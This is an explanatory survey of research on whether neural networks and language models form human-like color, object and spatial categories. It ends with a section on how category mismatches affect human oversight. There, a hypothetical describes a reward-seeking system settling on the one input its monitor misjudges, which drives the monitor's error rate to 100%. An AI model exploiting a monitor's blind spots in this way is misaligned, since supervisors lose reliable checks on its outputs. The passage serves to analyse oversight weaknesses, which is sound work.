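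A color-naming test could use variants, as the exam does. For each chip, a tester could prepare four versions that differ in the wording of the question, the size and position of the patch, and the gray of the background, then ask about each version many times. If the model calls a green chip *blue* in all four versions, a difference in color categories becomes a more likely explanation. If it does so only when the patch is small, the cause is probably a visual error.

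## Testing whether efficient communication explains the match

Some models divide colors much as people do without being trained to. One proposed explanation is that both face the same trade-off between a small vocabulary, which is simpler to learn and use, and a large one, which conveys more. If only a few vocabularies balance these demands well, people and models might reach the same ones independently. The earlier idea that languages group similar colors together took the number of categories as given, whereas the information bottleneck (IB) also accounts for the complexity of the categories.

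### What a word costs and what it buys

Zaslavsky and colleagues model a speaker who has seen a color and a listener who has not. The speaker is slightly unsure which color it was, so the speaker's meaning, M, is a set of probabilities over the possible colors (the world states, U). The speaker sends a word, W, and the listener uses it to form their own probabilities over the same colors. A good vocabulary brings the listener's probabilities close to the speaker's while using few bits.

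Complexity, I(M;W), is the number of bits that words carry about the speaker's meaning. Accuracy, I(W;U), is the number of bits they carry about the color itself. An efficient vocabulary minimizes

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth compared with a bit of complexity. When β is 1 or less, the best vocabulary is a single word for everything. As β grows without limit, every color gets its own word.

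Suppose there are only four colors, all equally common: light green, dark green, light blue and dark blue. A speaker who sees one of them assigns 80% probability to that color and 20% to the other shade of the same hue. The table compares five vocabularies, and a lower score is better.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Score at β = 2 | Score at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
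| *Green*, *blue* | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| *Light*, *dark* | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| Two greens, one blue | 1.5 | 1.14 | −0.78 | −3.06 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.28 | −0.56 | −3.11 |

Separating green from blue adds 1 bit of complexity and 1 bit of accuracy, because the speaker never confuses the two hues. Using *light* and *dark* instead adds the same complexity but only 0.28 bits of accuracy, because the speaker is unsure about lightness. Adding a third word to the green and blue words, to separate the greens, increases complexity by another 0.5 bits and accuracy by 0.14 bits. If each color has only one name, the third word is worth adding when β is above about 3.6, and so is a fourth word to separate the blues.

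For the 330 standard chips, Zaslavsky and colleagues replaced the 80% and 20% with a bell curve around each chip in CIELAB. A color 8 units from the chip gets 61% as much weight as the chip itself, and one 24 units away gets about 1%.

### How close human languages come to the limit

The best vocabularies for different values of β form a curve that marks the highest possible accuracy at each level of complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the languages of the World Color Survey fell short of this limit by an average of 0.18. Under an earlier principle, which measured complexity by the number of common color terms, the average shortfall was 0.70. They matched each language to an optimal vocabulary by adjusting only β. These vocabularies resembled the real ones, differing by an average gNID of 0.18, compared with 0.47 under the earlier principle.

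The theory does not explain why languages are as complex as they are, since a language with one color word and one with 330 could both lie on the curve. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) report that real languages occupy only a small segment near the simple end, where β is between 1 and 1.14.

The calculation also uses human data in two places. The theory starts from human color similarity, because it uses CIELAB. It also requires an estimate of how often speakers talk about each color, which Zaslavsky and colleagues made from color-naming data. They tested each language with an estimate made from other languages, but that estimate would still contain any pattern that all languages share. This second problem is probably minor, because Chaabouni and colleagues treated all colors as equally common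 and still found human languages near the limit.

The dependence on CIELAB matters more for testing a vision model, because the model's categories could suit its own color distances but look inefficient in CIELAB. A tester could calculate efficiency separately with CIELAB distances and with distances from the model's activity, to see whether the categories suit human vision, the model's representation or both.

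### Networks that invent color words

Chaabouni and colleagues had two networks develop a color vocabulary from scratch. On each turn, the speaker network received one of the 330 chips and sent one of 1,024 words, enough to give every chip its own. The listener network received the word and two chips and had to pick the one the speaker had seen. Training rewarded only correct choices. In 60 successful games, the networks' vocabularies came close to the limit and were about as complex as human ones. The networks' vocabularies tended to be more complex when the game included more similar pairs of chips.

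The game did not require such simple vocabularies. With categories from a standard clustering program, speaker and listener could pick the right chip every time, using 3.1 to 5.4 bits of complexity, depending on how similar the chips could be. The best networks used only 2.2 to 2.7 bits and were right 95% to 99% of the time.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this simplicity to the use of discrete messages. A discrete message is a single word, while a continuous one can blend several. The vocabularies were simplest when training allowed no blending and grew more complex as it allowed more. With the most blending, they were clearly less efficient. The researchers suggest that human color naming may be efficient because words are discrete, not because of anything specific to human biology.

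The experiment supports the first half of this claim better than the second. The networks received the chips as CIELAB coordinates, so they started with an approximation of human color vision. They compressed the colors without a human brain, but human biology had already shaped which colors were close together. The researchers also analyzed only games with a success rate of at least 95%, which excluded any vocabulary too simple for the task.

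### Efficient vocabularies unlike any human one

If efficiency determined where color boundaries fall, all efficient vocabularies of similar complexity should look alike. *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) tested this with 800 artificial vocabularies of three to ten words. Each word was centered on a random chip and was less likely to be used for chips further away in CIELAB. All 800 vocabularies were close to the efficiency limit, and they tended to be more efficient than the survey's languages. Yet 38% were unlike any of those languages, with a gNID of at least 0.29 from the nearest one.

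Real languages may have scored lower partly because the survey averages speakers' inconsistent answers, while the artificial vocabularies follow a smooth formula. Even so, efficiency doesn't show that a model's boundaries are human-like, because a model could be almost perfectly efficient and still divide colors as no known language does. The random artificial vocabularies could serve as a baseline for the model, much like the random groupings that Jraissati and Douven used for French.

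Carlsson and colleagues then looked for a process that would lead to the human vocabularies in particular. They simulated generations of networks, each with a speaker and a listener. A new speaker learned from 300 examples of how the previous speaker named colors. It then played a game with the listener, which had to pick the named color from all 330 chips and could earn a larger reward for a closer guess. The speaker then produced examples for the next generation.

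When the networks learned across generations without playing the game, their vocabularies were simpler than human ones, and about 6% of these runs ended with a single word for all colors. When they played the game without generations, their vocabularies were more complex than any in the survey. Combining the game with learning across generations produced vocabularies within the human range, even when the networks could use 100 words.

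The researchers also started the process from the 302 efficient vocabularies that were unlike any human language. Their average gNID from the nearest language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, while their median shortfall from the limit fell only from 0.09 to 0.07. The vocabularies became much more human-like with little gain in efficiency, so efficiency alone is unlikely to account for the change. The results for three-word vocabularies also suggest that something else contributes, because most of the simulated vocabularies resembled those of real languages even though the theoretical optimum does not. Carlsson and colleagues do not know which features of the process are responsible.

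In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained networks to pick the right color, convey what the speaker saw and keep complexity low, with an adjustable weight on each goal. The first two goals are separate because the most useful words for a task may not be the most informative in general. Suppose a passenger has two words for telling an inattentive driver which way the steering wheel points. If the task is to drive straight, the most useful words are *straight* and *veering*. The most informative pair divides the circle of angles in half, which would help with many other tasks but might not reveal whether the car is going straight.

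As Tucker and colleagues raised the weight on simplicity, the networks' vocabularies passed through the full range of complexity found in the survey. The average gNID between a survey language and the nearest of these vocabularies was 0.151, compared with 0.42 and 0.38 for two kinds of network trained only on the task. Some of this advantage probably comes from producing a series of vocabularies, which gives each language more chances of a close match. Training also included a small penalty that the researchers say biased the networks toward human-like naming. The experiment shows that these pressures can produce human-like vocabularies, but not whether a network trained without them would develop the same ones.

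### Passing invented words between language models

Language models might tend toward efficient categories without being trained to. To test this, Imel and Zaslavsky adapted an experiment in which Xu and colleagues had people pass invented color words along a chain. The model's prompt contained examples that paired three numbers with a made-up word, such as *Tovo* or *Feglu*. The numbers were a color chip's RGB values, but they were labeled only as "features". In the first generation, the pairings were random, with six examples per word.

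The model then labeled all 330 chips one at a time, with its ten latest answers in context. A random sample of its labels became the examples for the next generation, and the process continued for up to 13 generations. Each generation gets examples for only some of the chips and has to infer the rest, so any bias in how it does this builds up along the chain. Under certain assumptions, such a chain provably ends up reflecting the learners' expectations rather than the starting examples.

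All four main models moved from random labels to nearly efficient vocabularies in about four generations, roughly as quickly as people did. Gemini 2.0 ended with vocabularies that covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B ended with simpler ones.

The simpler vocabularies may reflect limited ability more than a preference. With 14 words, the prompt contained 84 examples, and the models often mislabeled even chips that were among those examples. Four smaller models did worse, with 19 of their 20 chains ending in one word for every color. A one-word vocabulary has no complexity and no accuracy, but it lies exactly on the IB curve and so gets a perfect efficiency score. Tests should therefore report complexity alongside efficiency.

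Imel and Zaslavsky also rotated the final vocabularies around the hue dimension. Rotation made Gemini's vocabularies significantly less efficient and less like human languages, so the position of the category boundaries mattered as well as the tidiness of the categories. The results for the other three models were less conclusive.

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that Gemini has a human-like bias toward efficiency and is not just imitating its training data. Using invented words prevents a model from copying English color names, but Gemini may have recognized the numbers as RGB codes and drawn on categories it already knew. The experiment used only RGB, and a general preference for efficient categories should also appear when colors are given in an unfamiliar code.

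Their extension beyond color raises the same doubt. It used Shepard circles, a classic set of stimuli in category research, which vary in size and in the angle of a line drawn from the center. The researchers combined eight sizes with eight angles to make 64 circles and allowed four labels. Gemini had trouble when it received each circle as a pair of numbers, and they suggest this is probably because no online text links such numbers to anything visible. When it saw images instead, its categories became more compact over the generations and used both size and angle. The researchers tested only Gemini and left measuring the efficiency of these categories for later work. A learner that gave each circle the label of the most similar example could also form compact groups.

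To find out whether Gemini recognized the colors, a tester could swap the red and blue values in every RGB code. The distances between the codes would stay the same, so Gemini would group the chips as before if it used only the numbers. If it recognized the codes as colors, it would treat reds as blues, and its boundaries would move to where people divide the swapped colors.

### Efficiency without a listener

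Imel and Zaslavsky's chains didn't require anyone to understand anyone else, so their results are evidence about learning, not communication. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, studied learning by itself. Their simulated learner stored colors and their names in a grid of 169 cells. Each new example changed the most similar cell and the cells around it, so similar colors tended to get the same name. As the learner acquired the survey's languages, its vocabulary stayed close to the efficiency limit throughout, even though it had no partner to communicate with.

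The researchers argue that learning and communication can pose the same problem. If learners extend a word to the same nearby colors that speakers might confuse, both processes compress colors in the same way. A vocabulary close to the limit is therefore poor evidence that a need to communicate produced it.

Gyevnar and colleagues also trained the learner on rotated versions of the languages, which were less efficient and harder to learn. However, they used the least efficient rotation of each language, which makes the real languages look more unusual than a comparison with random rotations would. Even these rotated versions stayed relatively close to the limit, further evidence that efficiency constrains boundaries only loosely.

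Color categories might also form because they help to identify objects. The object-trained network that de Vries and colleagues studied had several human-like color borders, although it never exchanged messages. Tan, Tegmark and Chuang tested this possibility with a related method in *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* (2022). They took about 80,000 objects of 18 kinds from photographs, reduced each to its average hue, and looked for the groupings of hues that best predicted the kind of object.

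With only a few categories, the best groupings were broadly reddish purples, greens and blues. But hue provided at most 0.12 bits of information about the kind of object, while identifying one of 18 equally common kinds takes 4.2 bits. No particular number of categories stood out, and Tan and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest that judging a banana's ripeness might be a better task than telling bananas from other objects. Their method ignored which hues were similar. It also left out lightness and saturation, so it could not have found a category like brown or pink.

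### When communication scatters the categories

Training networks to communicate can also make their categories less human-like. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, first trained a speaker network on color names that English speakers had used in a game with three color chips. They then had it play the game with a listener network, rewarding both for success. After this training, the listener picked the right chip 94% of the time, up from 87%, but the speaker's categories had broken up into scattered patches of color.

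The researchers measured this by convexity. A category is convex if it includes every color that lies between any two of its members. For each word, they found the smallest convex region of CIELAB that contained all its colors, calculated how much of that region the word covered, and averaged the results. They also measured how far each word's typical color had moved from its typical color for people. The table shows some of their results.

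| Training | Words used | Convexity | Distance from human colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human names only | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Then one listener | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Then 30 listeners | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| 30 listeners, rare words boosted to 100 examples | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| One listener, rare words boosted to 200 examples | 42.6 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| English speakers | 49.0 | 0.32 | – |

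Zhang and colleagues suggest that a pair of networks can develop private conventions. If the listener has learned that *green* also covers a few purples, the pair can keep communicating successfully with a category that would confuse anyone else. A speaker with 30 listeners has more trouble keeping such conventions, and its categories were more compact. Repeating the examples of rare words during the first stage of training also helped, but only up to a point. When the researchers used 200 examples of each rare word instead of 100, the speaker used more words and its categories became more scattered.

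The rules of the game may explain why communication had the opposite effect for Carlsson and colleagues. Their game rewarded near misses, so using one word for similar colors was a good strategy. Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the correct choice, and their speaker could see the other two chips, so it could choose a word that separated those three chips even if it used the same word for very different colors in other games.

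Compact color categories can still be in the wrong place. Without extra examples of rare words, increasing the number of listeners from one to 30 brought convexity almost to the human level but raised the distance from human colors from 39.7 to 49.2. The network closest to human colors after the game, at a distance of 27.1, had the least compact categories of all. English speakers score only 0.32 for convexity, probably because different people use overlapping words for the same shades. Aiming for the highest convexity would therefore favor the network trained only on human names, even though it used fewer than a third as many words as people did.

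## Extending the comparison to objects and spatial relations

Color is unusually easy to study. Three numbers describe any color, distances between colors roughly match how different they look to people, and researchers have recorded how speakers of 110 languages name the same 330 chips. Other domains rarely have even one of these advantages. Nobody knows how many measurements it takes to describe a household object. A spatial word like *behind* names a relation between two objects, often from someone's viewpoint.

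Agreement between a model and a language can also mean something different outside color. Wavelengths vary continuously, so nothing in the light itself separates green from blue, but many other domains have natural gaps. Walking and running differ mechanically, for example, and languages tend to have different words for them. If a model also separates the two, the agreement may simply reflect that mechanical difference.

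Some domains have a simple structure and good data from many languages. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* draws on 157 sets of names for days relative to today and 1,172 sets of words for siblings. Languages tend to treat the two sides of a domain alike, so the most common system of day names has a word for today and two on each side. But a day's position relative to today can't be shown to a vision model. The Shepard circles that Imel and Zaslavsky used have the opposite problem. Their sizes and angles are easy to measure, but languages have no established names for the circles.

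### Names for objects

Researchers who study object naming mostly use their own sets of pictures. Kučerová and List (2025), in *Everybody Likes to Sleep*, linked 17 of these sets covering 30 languages and found that only one concept, *bed*, appeared in all of them. Another 41 concepts appeared in at least 15. Two small sets, with 50 and 60 items, account for most of the gaps, but larger ones also include items that mean little elsewhere, such as a football helmet or a *churrera*, a device for making churros.

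One of the 17 collections comes closer to a standard set, with 500 items and data from at least 22 of the languages. But it can't show where one category ends and another begins, as the color chips can. A picture meant to prompt the word *bed* usually shows an obvious bed, much as a focal color is an obvious red. To find the boundary between *bed* and *sofa*, a tester would also need pictures of daybeds and futons.

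In 1999, the psychologist Barbara Malt and colleagues studied objects that were harder to classify, asking speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese to name 60 household containers and sort them by similarity. The three groups agreed much more about which containers were similar than about which shared a name. The most common Chinese name covered 40 of the 60, while English speakers divided most of them among *bottle*, *jar* and *container*.

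Containers that formed a cluster of similar objects tended to share a name in each language. Languages can therefore differ most over the containers that fall between clusters. Languages can also group objects through grammar. When Mandarin speakers count objects, they must add a classifier, a word that depends on the kind of object. Dutch has no such system, but Dutch speakers are still sensitive to the similarities between objects that share a Mandarin classifier.

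A tester therefore needs two human standards for objects, similarity judgments and names. Similarity judgments from one community may serve fairly well for another, but names have to come from a particular language. A network could match all three groups' similarity judgments of containers and still not divide the containers the way any of the three languages does.

Without a measured space, the tester also has to replace several of the controls used for color. A rotation test is impossible because objects have no hue circle. Random shuffling is too easy to beat, so a tougher baseline would group the containers by simple measurements such as height and neck width. To locate a boundary, the tester could render a series of containers whose necks widen gradually from a typical bottle to a typical jar. Equal steps in width might not look equal, so the tester would first have to measure how small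 a change people can notice.

### How people and networks judge similarity

Human judgments of images in THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, provide a standard for similarity. Participants saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) used 4.7 million of these judgments to find out which properties people and networks rely on.

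Their main network was VGG-16, trained on ImageNet's object labels. They gave it 24,102 photographs, 13 of each kind of object, and recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer. To measure how similar two photographs were, they multiplied the corresponding activity values and added up the products. For each of 20 million sets of three photographs, they counted the pair with the highest total as the most similar and the third photograph as the odd one out.

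They then had a program give each image scores on a small number of dimensions, choosing the scores that best predicted the odd-one-out choices. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70. This invented example has only two:

| Object | People: animal | People: round | Network: animal | Network: round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Curled-up hedgehog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
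| Ball | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

People and the network have the same two dimensions but weight them differently. For people, the similarity between the cat and the hedgehog is 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4, and the similarity between the hedgehog and the ball is 2, so the ball is the odd one out. For the network, the similarity between the cat and the hedgehog is only 1, and the similarity between the hedgehog and the ball is still 2, so the cat is the odd one out.

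Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, sorted the dimensions into semantic (such as food), visual (such as roundness), mixed, and unclear. The dimensions from people were mainly semantic, while the network had a larger share of visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same tendency, including CLIP, though its visual bias was smaller than that of VGG-16.

People's overall pattern of similarities correlated at 0.55 with VGG-16's, and the best-matched dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. But dimensions that looked alike could cover different things. On one that seemed to represent animals, the network gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring images for both people and the network would have missed this.

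Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. People and the network often picked the same odd one out for different reasons. Plain color chips are poorly suited to revealing such mismatches because they have little meaning beyond their appearance.

The human judgments may overstate the difference. People choosing among a cat, a hedgehog and a ball can think about what the objects are, even if they recognized them by their appearance. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people's rapid recognition of objects has a visual bias like the networks'. VGG-16 is also an old design, and de Vries and colleagues found the usual color structure in every network they tested except the similar VGG-19.

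*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models classified images better but did not consistently come closer to human similarity judgments. Food and animal concepts were easy to recover from the networks' activity, but representations of sports-related and royal objects matched human judgments poorly. A linear transformation of this activity, which reweights and combines the existing numbers, substantially improved the match, even on new images. Much of the information people use was therefore already present but wrongly weighted. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues retrained models to match human similarity judgments more closely.

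### What networks have in common

The finding that networks favor visual properties might seem to conflict with newer work on a much larger set of models. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) described each of 162 vision models with 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. The researchers then asked online participants to label 1,059 of these dimensions.

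Participants rated 78% of the least shared dimensions as neither semantic nor visual, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% were semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions correctly predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half and the 33% that guessing would give.

The two results are compatible because a dimension can be shared by many models without being influential. Dimensions found in only one model contributed about as much to its similarity judgments as shared ones did. A model can therefore share a concept such as "animal" with most other models and still rely heavily on visual properties.

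The newer work also provides the best evidence that a finding about color extends to objects. It included networks from Taskonomy, the collection Akbarinia used to compare training tasks. Networks trained on semantic tasks had the most widely shared object dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional and other geometric tasks, then those trained on flat-image tasks. Object classification ranked highest and noise removal lowest. Akbarinia found much the same order when ranking the networks by how closely their color categories matched people's.

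However, Mahner and colleagues scored these networks by their similarity to other networks, not to people. Models with more widely shared dimensions also tended to predict human choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across all 162 models.

Training on language had a less clear effect for objects than for colors. Gokan and Shapiro had reported that it gave networks a shared set of color categories. For objects, Mahner and colleagues compared nine networks trained on the same collection of images, using the images alone, images matched with captions, or both methods together. The dimensions of the networks trained only to match captions were shared slightly less widely than those of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine networks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the test covered only the second-to-last layer.

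### Tight fit and loose fit

Different languages can group the same spatial scenes into categories that only partly overlap. English speakers put an apple *in* a bowl and a cassette *in* its case, but a ring *on* a finger and a cup *on* a table. Korean speakers use the verb *kkita* for both the cassette and the ring, because both fit tightly.

| Action | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Putting an apple in a bowl | *in* | *nehta* |
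| Putting a cassette in its case | *in* | *kkita* |
| Putting a ring on a finger | *on* | *kkita* |
| Putting a cup on a table | *on* | *nohta* |

If these four actions are equally common, the Korean verb leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the English word, and the English word leaves 1 bit about the Korean verb. Neither language's categories simply subdivide the other's, and the NID between the two languages is 0.67. A model that grouped the cassette with the ring would look mistaken to an English speaker, but Korean uses the same verb for both.

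As with color, infants seem to make some of these distinctions before they learn words for them. In 2004, the psychologists Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke reported that five-month-olds from English-speaking homes noticed the difference between tight and loose fit, which the English words *in* and *on* don't express.

Tightness is easier to measure than most properties of objects. A tester could render a peg in a series of holes, each slightly wider than the last, and ask a model in Korean which verb applies. The images would have to show the gap clearly, perhaps in cross-section, or the model might give the wrong verb only because the gap was hard to see.

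### Left, right and in front

Other spatial words depend on a frame of reference, the system of directions a speaker uses. An absolute frame uses fixed directions such as north. An intrinsic frame uses the parts of an object, so something near a car's headlights is in front of the car wherever the speaker stands. A relative frame uses a viewer's position, as when someone looking at a tree says a ball is to the left of the tree.

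Most languages allow more than one frame of reference, but speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use only the absolute one. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* also describes Australian systems based on rivers, coasts, wind or hills, which use word pairs such as *upstream* and *downstream*. A photograph usually doesn't show which way is north or downstream, so a tester would have to supply that information before asking a model to use these words.

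Even speakers who use a relative frame can disagree about which side of an object is its front. A ball, for example, has no front of its own, so speakers have to assign one. English speakers treat the ball as a mirror image of the viewer. Hausa speakers, in West Africa, tend to treat it as facing the same way as the viewer, and Tamil speakers, in South Asia, tend to treat it like a person who has turned around to face the viewer.

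| Position of the red ball | English (reflected) | Hausa (translated) | Tamil (rotated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer to the viewer | In front | Behind | In front |
| Further from the viewer | Behind | In front | Behind |
| On the viewer's left | Left | Left | Right |
| On the viewer's right | Right | Right | Left |

All three conventions divide the space around the blue ball into the same four regions and differ only in how they name them. NID doesn't depend on names, so the distance between any two of the conventions would be 0. This is an advantage when comparing color categories across languages, but here it would hide the whole difference, so a tester has to check which word the model uses for each region.

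### The COMFORT evaluation

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, built a test called COMFORT to find out which conventions models follow. They rendered scenes in which one ball moved around another in 36 steps of 10 degrees. For each image, they asked the model whether the first ball was in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of the second, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no".

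In a second set of scenes, a basketball moved around one of ten objects that have a front, such as a car, a dog or a chair. A person also stood in the scene, so a question could refer to the viewpoint of the camera, the person or the object.

The researchers compared each model's answers with an ideal curve for each convention:

ideal probability of "yes" = (cos θ + 1) / 2

Here θ is the angle between the ball's position and the exact direction the word names under that convention. The ideal curve is 1 in the exact direction, 0.75 at 60 degrees from it, 0.5 at 90 degrees and 0 on the opposite side. The error is the typical distance between the ideal curve and the model's answers, after rescaling to offset models' tendency to answer yes. The table shows errors, multiplied by 100, for the scenes with two balls. Random answers had an error of about 46.

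| Model | Reflected (English) | Translated (Hausa) | Rotated (Tamil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 20.0 | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.7 | 34.5 | 49.0 |
| MiniCPM-V | 22.4 | 44.0 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 43.9 | 40.5 | 44.2 |

Six of the nine models clearly fit the English convention best. The other three, including InstructBLIP-7B, fit none of the conventions. These three also did badly when asked which objects were in the scene, so their poor results probably reflect perceptual errors more than a different way of dividing space.

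Some of this would not have shown up in the models' answers alone. GLaMM, one of the six models, was right 47.2% of the time, the same score as always saying yes, because 17 of the 36 positions counted as correct for each word. Yet its probability of saying yes rose and fell with the ball's position roughly as the English convention predicts, so the model did have a rough spatial category.

When the object had a front and the question specified no viewpoint, the same six models' answers fit the camera's viewpoint best, as English speakers' answers usually would. GPT-4o's error was 35.1 for the camera's viewpoint, 50.9 for the object's and 51.3 for the person's. Most of this advantage came from *left* and *right*. For *behind*, GPT-4o's answers fit the object's viewpoint slightly better than the camera's.

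The models had much more trouble when the question specified a viewpoint. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time from the camera's viewpoint, but no model did well from the other two, where GPT-4o averaged only about 51%, close to chance.

People switch viewpoints routinely, for example when telling someone across a table that the salt is on their left. A model that can use only the camera's viewpoint may look human-like in a test that requires no other. Lee and colleagues suggest that online images encourage reliance on the camera's viewpoint, because people usually describe a picture from the viewer's perspective. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may be more flexible.

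### Whose conventions did the models follow?

Lee and colleagues translated the questions into 109 languages and asked GPT-4o to answer them. The table shows GPT-4o's errors from the camera's viewpoint in three of those languages.

| Language of the question | Reflected | Translated | Rotated | Speakers' usual convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 53.7 | 57.3 | Reflected |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 53.0 | 56.1 | Translated |
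| Tamil | 40.4 | 51.1 | 55.2 | Rotated |

GPT-4o followed the English convention in all three. Its answers fit a relative frame best in nearly all 109 languages. The exceptions were a few languages with little training data, such as Konkani and Amharic, where its answers were close to random. Lee and colleagues conclude that English may override other languages' conventions, and point out that developers often train multilingual models on captions machine-translated from English.

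Several features of the test could have exaggerated the effect. The questions were machine translations, and the test used only the four exact directions. The scenes contained objects with a front, but conventions for assigning a front matter most for objects without one, such as balls. The researchers also took the human conventions from earlier descriptions of the languages instead of showing speakers the same images. Some Hausa speakers might have answered as GPT-4o did, since Hausa allows the English reading, though speakers use it less.

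Knowing another language can also shift people's conventions. Lee and colleagues cite research in which native speakers of Indigenous languages who knew more Spanish used the Spanish convention more often in their own language. A tester should therefore record which other languages the human participants speak.

The result contrasts with color, where GPT-4 could reproduce both English and Russian naming from color codes. One possible reason is that Russian marks its distinction with two words, *goluboy* and *siniy*, which a model can learn from Russian text. The Hausa word for *in front* has an ordinary English translation, which doesn't show that the Hausa word may refer to the opposite side of a ball. Text translated from English would make this problem worse, because it would pair Hausa words with scenes described by English conventions.

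### Which color findings apply elsewhere?

The table compares several findings about color with the results for objects and space. A dash means none of these experiments tested the finding.

| Finding about color | Objects | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
| Languages place some boundaries differently | Holds for containers | Holds for Korean and English |
| The training task affects how human-like a network is | Probably holds | – |
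| Training on language makes networks more alike | No clear effect | – |
| A model can follow the naming of the language it is asked about | – | Fails for GPT-4o in Hausa and Tamil |
| Some boundaries stay in place when the test range moves | – | – |
| Categories are close to the limit of efficiency | – | – |

Spatial direction would be the easiest place to test whether category boundaries stay in place, because positions around an object form a measurable circle, much like hues. A tester could repeat the moving-band test of de Vries and colleagues with positions instead of hues. If a boundary between *left* and *in front* stayed near the diagonal as the bands moved, the network would have a spatial category that did not depend on the training positions.

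Testing efficiency would be harder, especially for objects, because the information bottleneck calculation would need a substitute for CIELAB. The odd-one-out judgments might provide one, but they reflect what people know about objects as well as how the objects look. A test based on them would measure whether a vocabulary suits human knowledge, so a network that relied on appearance could seem inefficient even if its categories suited its own representation perfectly.

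## Deciding what a mismatch means for human oversight

To supervise an AI system through words, people need human-legible concepts, meaning concepts they can understand and apply themselves. Whether a misplaced category boundary causes harm depends on how supervisors use the concept and which cases the model is given.

### What each method assumes

A supervisor can train a linear probe to detect a named concept, such as weapons, using a model's activity on images with and without weapons. The examples need to show where the concept's boundary lies, and clear examples may not.

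Suppose a model's activity arranges the same eight hues in an even circle, and language A divides them into 1–4 and 5–8. A probe trained only on hue 3 from the first category and hue 8 from the second would assign every other hue to the nearer of the two, so it would get hues 1 and 5 wrong. The mismatch would come from the probe, because the model keeps all eight hues apart.

A concept bottleneck model has to reach its decision through named features. In a bird classifier, for example, one part of the network scores a photograph for features that people chose, such as a red head or a striped wing. Another part identifies the species from those scores alone. A person can read the scores and correct any that are wrong.

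This assumes that each score measures only the concept it is named after, but a score can carry extra information. If heads of one species usually score 0.7 for "red" and heads of another score 0.9, the network can use the difference to tell the species apart, while a person would read both scores as "red". Someone who corrects 0.7 to 1 may then accidentally change the predicted species.

Researchers also label features that a network developed without being trained to. They name a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and assume that weaker activations follow the same concept. That assumption can be wrong. On the "animal" dimension that Mahner and colleagues found in VGG-16, some animals scored very low and cages scored high.

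The easiest way to oversee a model is to ask it what it sees or why it acted. The supervisor then has to assume that the model uses words as the supervisor does and that its description matches whatever drives its behavior.

### One error in eight or one in three

Model B divides the hues into 1–5 and 6–8, so it miscategorizes only hue 5. Its error rate depends on how often it receives hue 5.

| Hues received, all equally often | Share that B misreports |
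|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1 in 8 |
| 2, 3, 6 and 7 | None |
| 4–6 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 only | All |

A supervisor who tests B on clear cases will see a perfect score. Random testing is better but can still miss the error, since ten hues drawn at random include no hue 5 about 26% of the time. Real models have the same weakness. GLM4.1V, for example, named every typical color chip correctly but probably only about two-thirds of the others.

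The average can also understate the errors that matter most. If A's second category represents unsafe products on an assembly line, B misclassifies one in eight products overall but one in four of the unsafe ones.

Inputs can drift toward a boundary without anyone planning it. Suppose a monitor based on B approves hues 1–5, and another system earns a reward for producing the highest-numbered hue that the monitor approves. That system will settle on hue 5, the only hue the monitor gets wrong. The monitor's error rate will then rise from 12.5% to 100%, although the monitor has not changed.

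Model C, with categories 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8, does not have this problem. If a supervisor reads its last two categories as A's second category, every report will be correct for any mix of inputs. Instructions are harder to translate than reports. If the supervisor asks for something in A's second category, C has two categories to choose from, and A's word covers both.

### Whose concept is it?

C's reports translate perfectly into A, but not into every language. Suppose speakers of another language put the boundary one hue later, giving 1–5 and 6–8. For them, B makes no mistakes, but C's middle category combines hues 5 and 6, which they separate. Even the best translation of C's labels therefore gets one of the eight hues wrong.

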